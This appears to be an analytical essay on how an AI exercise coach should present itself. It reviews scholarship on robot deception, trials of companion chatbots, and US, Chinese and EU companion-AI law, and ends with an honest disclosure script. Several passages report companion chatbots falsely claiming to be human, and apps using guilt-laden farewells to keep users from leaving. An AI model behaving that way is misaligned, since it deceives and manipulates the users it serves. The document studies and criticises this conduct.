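- They ask the coach about things it was never tested on, such as a swollen knee, and act on the answers.
- They keep following a function after the coach has told them it isn't working.
- They ignore correct warnings or switch them off, which means trust has fallen too far.
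- They drop a safeguard because the coach is there, for instance by lifting heavy weights without a spotter.

The last pattern justifies switching off the weight advice the same day, because the log won't record how many of those lifts nearly went wrong.

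## What a character may say about itself: honesty, attachment and the law

An exercise coach that gives only safe advice can still mislead its user about what it is. Suppose she returns after eight days away and the coach greets her with "I am human", "I missed you" or "I am here to help you exercise". Few people would defend "I am human" if she sincerely wanted to know whether it was, while "I am here to help you exercise" is usually harmless. "I missed you" is harder to judge, because a friendly person might say it, she may enjoy hearing it, and she probably doesn't take it literally.

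### Is simulated feeling a lie?

Amanda and Noel Sharkey argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021) that a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it. A designer may only want to make a toy more appealing, but if a child believes that the toy loves her, it has deceived her. The Sharkeys therefore look at what the person believes and whether the belief does harm. Someone who thinks a robot cares about her may see less of other people, and someone who overrates a robot's understanding may let it make decisions it isn't fit to make.

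John Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) sorts deception by what the robot misrepresents. A robot may give a false signal about the outside world, for instance by claiming that someone is waiting for the squat rack when nobody is. It may signal a feeling or ability that it lacks, which Danaher calls superficial state deception. It may also conceal one that it has, such as the ability to record when its camera is still running. He calls this hidden state deception and considers it a form of betrayal. He doubts that the superficial kind is really deception. He argues that we can judge even a friend's feelings only by how the friend behaves, so if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares, there is no further fact for it to misrepresent.

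In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger focus more on what a company gains from people's reactions. They call it dishonest anthropomorphism when a design uses human-like features to exploit habits that people can't easily switch off. For example, a robot might close its eyes while a camera elsewhere in its body keeps filming. The robot has said nothing false, and the people in the room know it is a machine, but they may still relax as if nobody were watching.

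The defence against all this is that users knowingly join in a fiction. Raffaele Rodogno explored this idea in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (2016). A reader who cries over a character in a novel isn't mistaken about reality, and perhaps someone touched by a robot's greeting isn't either.

Applied to the three greetings, the four positions give these answers:

| Position | "I am human" | "I missed you" | "I am here to help you exercise" |
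|---|---|---|---|
| The Sharkeys | Deceives anyone who believes it, whoever wrote it | Deceives her if she believes it, and is wrong if the belief harms her | Fine, unless she concludes that the coach would notice an injury |
| Danaher | False, because no behaviour can give a program a human body | Not deception if the coach consistently acts as if it had missed her | Betrayal if the company has secretly tuned the coach to prolong subscriptions |
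| Leong and Selinger | Dishonest | Dishonest if the company uses her reaction to get money or data | Dishonest if the friendly manner makes her forget the camera |
| Knowing fiction | Acceptable in a role she chose, but not as a sincere answer | Acceptable while she knows it is a game and can stop | Not fiction, because she acts on it |

Danaher's argument is the strongest defence of "I missed you", but the sentence seems to fail his own test. A friend who had missed her would have done something during those eight days, such as calling her. The coach did nothing, so the sentence has no behaviour to describe.

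The defence that a character's claims about itself are fiction works for a lot of harmless play, and it explains how people can be polite to a machine while insisting that it has no feelings. It fails when the character asks for something real, for example by pleading with the user not to leave, which a novel can't do. The safest choice for a coaching character is to replace "I missed you" with "Your last session was eight days ago", which starts the same conversation and is true.

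### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

Some chatbots still give a false answer to the simple question of whether they are human. In November 2026, the law scholar Andelka Phillips put that question to seven chatbots on five companion services, which sell chatbots as friends or partners. Phillips reported in *The Ticker Tape* that five of them more or less said they were human.

An Oscar Wilde character on Character.ai replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". This may be a fair line of dialogue, since anyone who opens a chat with a writer who died in 1900 has chosen a fiction. It is harder to excuse a Nastia chatbot that called itself "fully flesh and blood", or a Nomi chatbot that said it definitely thought it was human. Another Nastia chatbot admitted to being "not quite human", and a Kindroid character said it was "mostly" human and had been born that way. Pi said at once that it was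 an AI.

Phillips offers these replies as illustrations, so five out of seven is not an estimate of how often companions lie. She also quotes only the conversations, not any notice that an app may have displayed around them. But a language model playing a role can't reliably tell whether a question is part of the game, and a wrong guess can deceive someone who asked sincerely. The coach should therefore leave its role and answer truthfully every time.

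### What attachment does to people

A truthful answer won't prevent attachment, because people grow attached to machines they know are machines. Hamada and Gu mention the memorial services that Japanese Buddhist temples have held since 2015 for AIBO robot dogs beyond repair. One priest commemorated nearly 900 of the dogs. It is harder to say whether such attachments leave people better or worse off.

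The largest randomised trial is by Cathy Fang and others (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. The researchers also randomly assigned them to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Hamada and Gu report that typing or talking made no significant difference to how lonely people were or how much they socialised with real people.

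People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. This result gets most of the attention, but the researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot more. An early version of the paper also reported that voice looked better than text among light users but not among heavy ones. That comparison has the same weakness, since people chose how much to talk. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one made people lonelier than having none.

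Lonely users report benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by Julian De Freitas and others, found in experiments that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and others of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3 per cent said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The experiments measured short-term relief, and the survey had no comparison group.

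Yang (2026), in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, mentions a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users, which found that companions can ease loneliness but linked long-term use to more anxiety and depression. The causation could run either way, because people who are getting worse have more reason to seek comfort. The evidence doesn't justify withholding companions from lonely adults, but companies shouldn't advertise them as a treatment for loneliness.

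#### Characters that won't say goodbye

The evidence of harm is better for one design, in which the character tries to stop the user from leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and two colleagues collected 1,200 replies that six popular companion apps gave when users said goodbye. In roughly four in ten, the character tried to keep the user there, for example by making her feel guilty, hinting at something she would miss, or describing itself as physically holding her back. One of the apps, Flourish, used none of these tactics, which shows that a companion app can exist without them.

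The researchers then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults. People continued the conversation up to 14 times as much after a manipulative farewell as after a plain one. The multiple is large partly because people write very little after a plain farewell. They stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app.

These results also count against relying on disclosure alone, because a person can know she is talking to a program and still want to hear what it was about to tell her.

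#### When the company closes

Moxie, a $799 robot for children aged about five to ten, needed the servers of its maker, Embodied, to hold a conversation. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it had run out of money and that the robots would soon stop working. Parents posted videos of their children crying at the news, and Embodied sent families a letter to help them explain the shutdown. Embodied later worked on software that would let owners run Moxie without the company's servers.

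Nobody counted how many children were upset or for how long, and parents are more likely to film a child who cries than one who doesn't. Research on adults is more systematic. Hamada and Gu describe a study that analysed 54,861 posts and surveyed 1,452 people after Replika removed erotic role-play and after OpenAI introduced GPT-5. Complaints, talk of loss and demands for the old version all increased. A software update can therefore feel like a bereavement to some users, even though the product still works.

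The risk extends beyond small robot companies. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection in mid-October 2026. Before selling the coach, the company should decide how much notice users would get of a shutdown, whether the robot could still count squats without a server, and what would happen to users' conversations.

### The law as of December 2026

Most of the rules require that people know they are talking to a machine. China's rules and New York's new law for minors also restrict the relationship between the person and the machine.

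| Law | Products covered | What the company must do | What it must avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion laws in twelve US states | Mostly human-like chatbots that sustain a relationship | Say that the user is talking to AI, and respond to signs of suicide or self-harm | Claims to be human, to anyone in Washington and to minors in several other states |
| New York's S9051B, from 1 January 2027 | Most generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation | Check age before offering the listed features to adults | Twelve features, for users under 18 |
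| China's interim measures, since 15 July 2026 | Public services that offer sustained emotional interaction | Say that it is AI, give a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and announce a closure | Encouraging dependence, obstructing exit, and virtual relatives or partners for minors |
| Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, since 2 August 2026 | AI that interacts directly with people, including robots and avatars | Say that it is AI by the first interaction | Vague or hidden notices |

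#### Twelve American states

The companion laws of New York, California and Hawaii are already in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, so a coaching bot could fall under their laws even if it isn't designed to act as a friend. All of these states except Hawaii exempt chatbots used for business or other narrow purposes.

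Most of the laws require extra protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content, giving parents controls and not offering rewards for staying longer. Several also bar a chatbot from presenting itself as a mental health professional. Colorado extends this to other licensed professions, including dietetics, so a coach there shouldn't call itself a dietitian when it discusses protein.

New York's 2025 companion law requires a notice at the start of a conversation and again at least every three hours. California requires a similar three-hour reminder for users it knows to be minors. These three-hour reminders will rarely reach the people they are meant for. In the trial by Fang and others, people averaged just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. A coach whose sessions last 20 minutes would never have to give the three-hour reminder.

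#### New York's law for minors

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in writing or sound. It therefore applies to a talking robot as well as an app, but not to a coach that plays fixed recordings. It exempts customer service, internal business tools, and efficiency, research or technical assistance that can't stray from its topic. An exercise coach doesn't clearly fit any of these exemptions.

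Some of the twelve banned features concern suicide, secrecy or sexual content. Others would rule out ordinary coaching lines:

| Banned feature | Line at risk | Safer line |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is alive or feels human emotions | "I missed you." | "Ready to start?" |
| Implying a professional relationship or a position of authority | "I'm your coach." | "This is an AI exercise program." |
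| Flattery | "You're amazing." | "That was ten squats." |
| Unprompted questions about the user's emotions | "You seem sad. What's wrong?" | "Do you want another set?" |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | "How is your knee?" | "Does anything hurt today?" |

The last row conflicts with good safety practice, because a coach ought to remember an injury. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats a more serious example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a candy bar with peanuts in it, but the chatbot may not be allowed to use the allergy information. The restriction applies to information from the user, so a parent might be able to enter an injury in the settings instead. The company should ask a lawyer before relying on that.

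The bill applies to a feature that produces such output "at any point", which leaves it unclear whether a single stray sentence is a violation. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Tech:NYC, an industry group, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools. That worry seems reasonable for the clauses on memory and professional roles, but not for those on suicide or secrecy.

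The law will affect adults too. A company may offer the listed features only to users whose age it has checked, and it can accept a user's own word only if she says she is a minor. Adults therefore get the children's version until they prove their age. California chose a more flexible approach in September, when it required developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits.

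#### China

China's measures apply to services for the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide sustained emotional interaction, whether or not the character has a body. The Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa has published the full text in Japanese (シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). The measures exclude customer service, work and education tools unless they also provide such interaction. They probably don't cover a coach that only counts squats, but they probably would if it also comforted a lonely user every evening.

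Providers may not make emotional dependence or the replacement of human contact a goal of the service. They must prominently remind users who show signs of excessive dependence that the content comes from AI. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation, which bans the farewells that De Freitas found. Children under 14 need a parent's consent. Where other laws set no penalty, fines for serious violations run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan. That is little for a large company, but the authorities can also order it to suspend the service.

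The measures led China's two largest AI platforms to shut down customised characters with which millions of people had formed relationships, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. The platforms gave only ten days' notice and closed the characters on the day the measures took effect. The measures require advance notice where possible but don't specify how long. A rule against dependence should also say how to end a relationship that already exists.

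#### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026. The only grace period, which ended on 2 December, was for machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems already on the market by 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Companies outside the EU must comply if they sell there.

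The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots, robotic pets, voice assistants, chatbots and avatars as covered. Simple rule-based reply systems don't count as AI for this purpose. A company can skip the notice telling users that they are interacting with AI if this is already obvious, and visible mechanical parts help make it so. The exception doesn't apply if children or other vulnerable people may use the product and find it less obvious. The guidelines require a notice for lifelike robotic pets.

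A sentence in the terms and conditions doesn't count as disclosure, and neither does calling the character an "assistant" or saying it "uses LLMs". One prominent notice is usually enough, but companions and health advisers will probably need periodic reminders. The system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. Phillips works in England, where Article 50 doesn't apply, so her examples don't show that those services break EU law. Someone in Dublin could find out whether they do by asking them the same question.

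Article 50 allows a character to say "I missed you", provided the user knows it is a machine. Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Hong Wu argues EU law as a whole is badly suited to emotional dependence and proposes a duty of care that would fall mainly on the application's operator. The Chinese and New York rules show how hard such a duty is to write, because a vague rule leaves it unclear what is forbidden, while a precise one may forbid harmless questions, such as asking about a user's sore knee.

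### A disclosure script and what it costs

This script is for an adult, and users under 18 in New York would get the safer lines in the table above.

| Moment | What the coach or app says |
|---|---|
| Before she pays | "This is an AI coaching service." |
| First session | "I'm an AI exercise program. I count squats through your camera. No person is watching." |
| She returns after eight days | "Your last session was eight days ago. Shall we start with two sets?" |
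| She asks whether it is human | "No. I'm an AI program." |
| She says she missed it | "Thank you. I'm a program, so I don't miss people, but your next set is ready." |
| She says goodbye | "Goodbye. Your next session is on Thursday at seven." |
| The service is closing | "This service ends on 30 June. You can download your exercise record until then." |

Everything the character says has to be true, so it cannot say "No person is watching" if staff ever review the video. When a user asks whether the character is human, a fixed program should supply the answer, because a language model might make one up. The fixed program should also end the session after the goodbye.

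Nobody has measured how much less effective this script would make an exercise coach, but the trials described earlier suggest that the difference would be small. Warm AI had lost most of its advantage by the end of the British trial, and the friendly Laura didn't get people to exercise more. Disclosure did reduce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but players in that game can gain by cheating their partner, whereas people have nothing to gain by cheating an exercise coach.

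A company that measures use in minutes would record somewhat less of it if its character let users leave without clinging. Suppose a user does twelve 20-minute exercise sessions a month, and a clinging farewell would keep her two minutes longer after four in ten of them. An honest goodbye would then reduce her recorded time by about 10 minutes out of 250, or 4 per cent, but she would do the same amount of exercise.

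The number of subscriptions lost is harder to guess, because an affectionate coach might keep some customers and drive others away. The company can't test this by removing the AI notice, which the law requires in many places. But it can randomly give half of its adult users a warmer but still truthful greeting, such as "Good to have you back on the programme", and compare the two groups' completed sessions and cancellations after three months.
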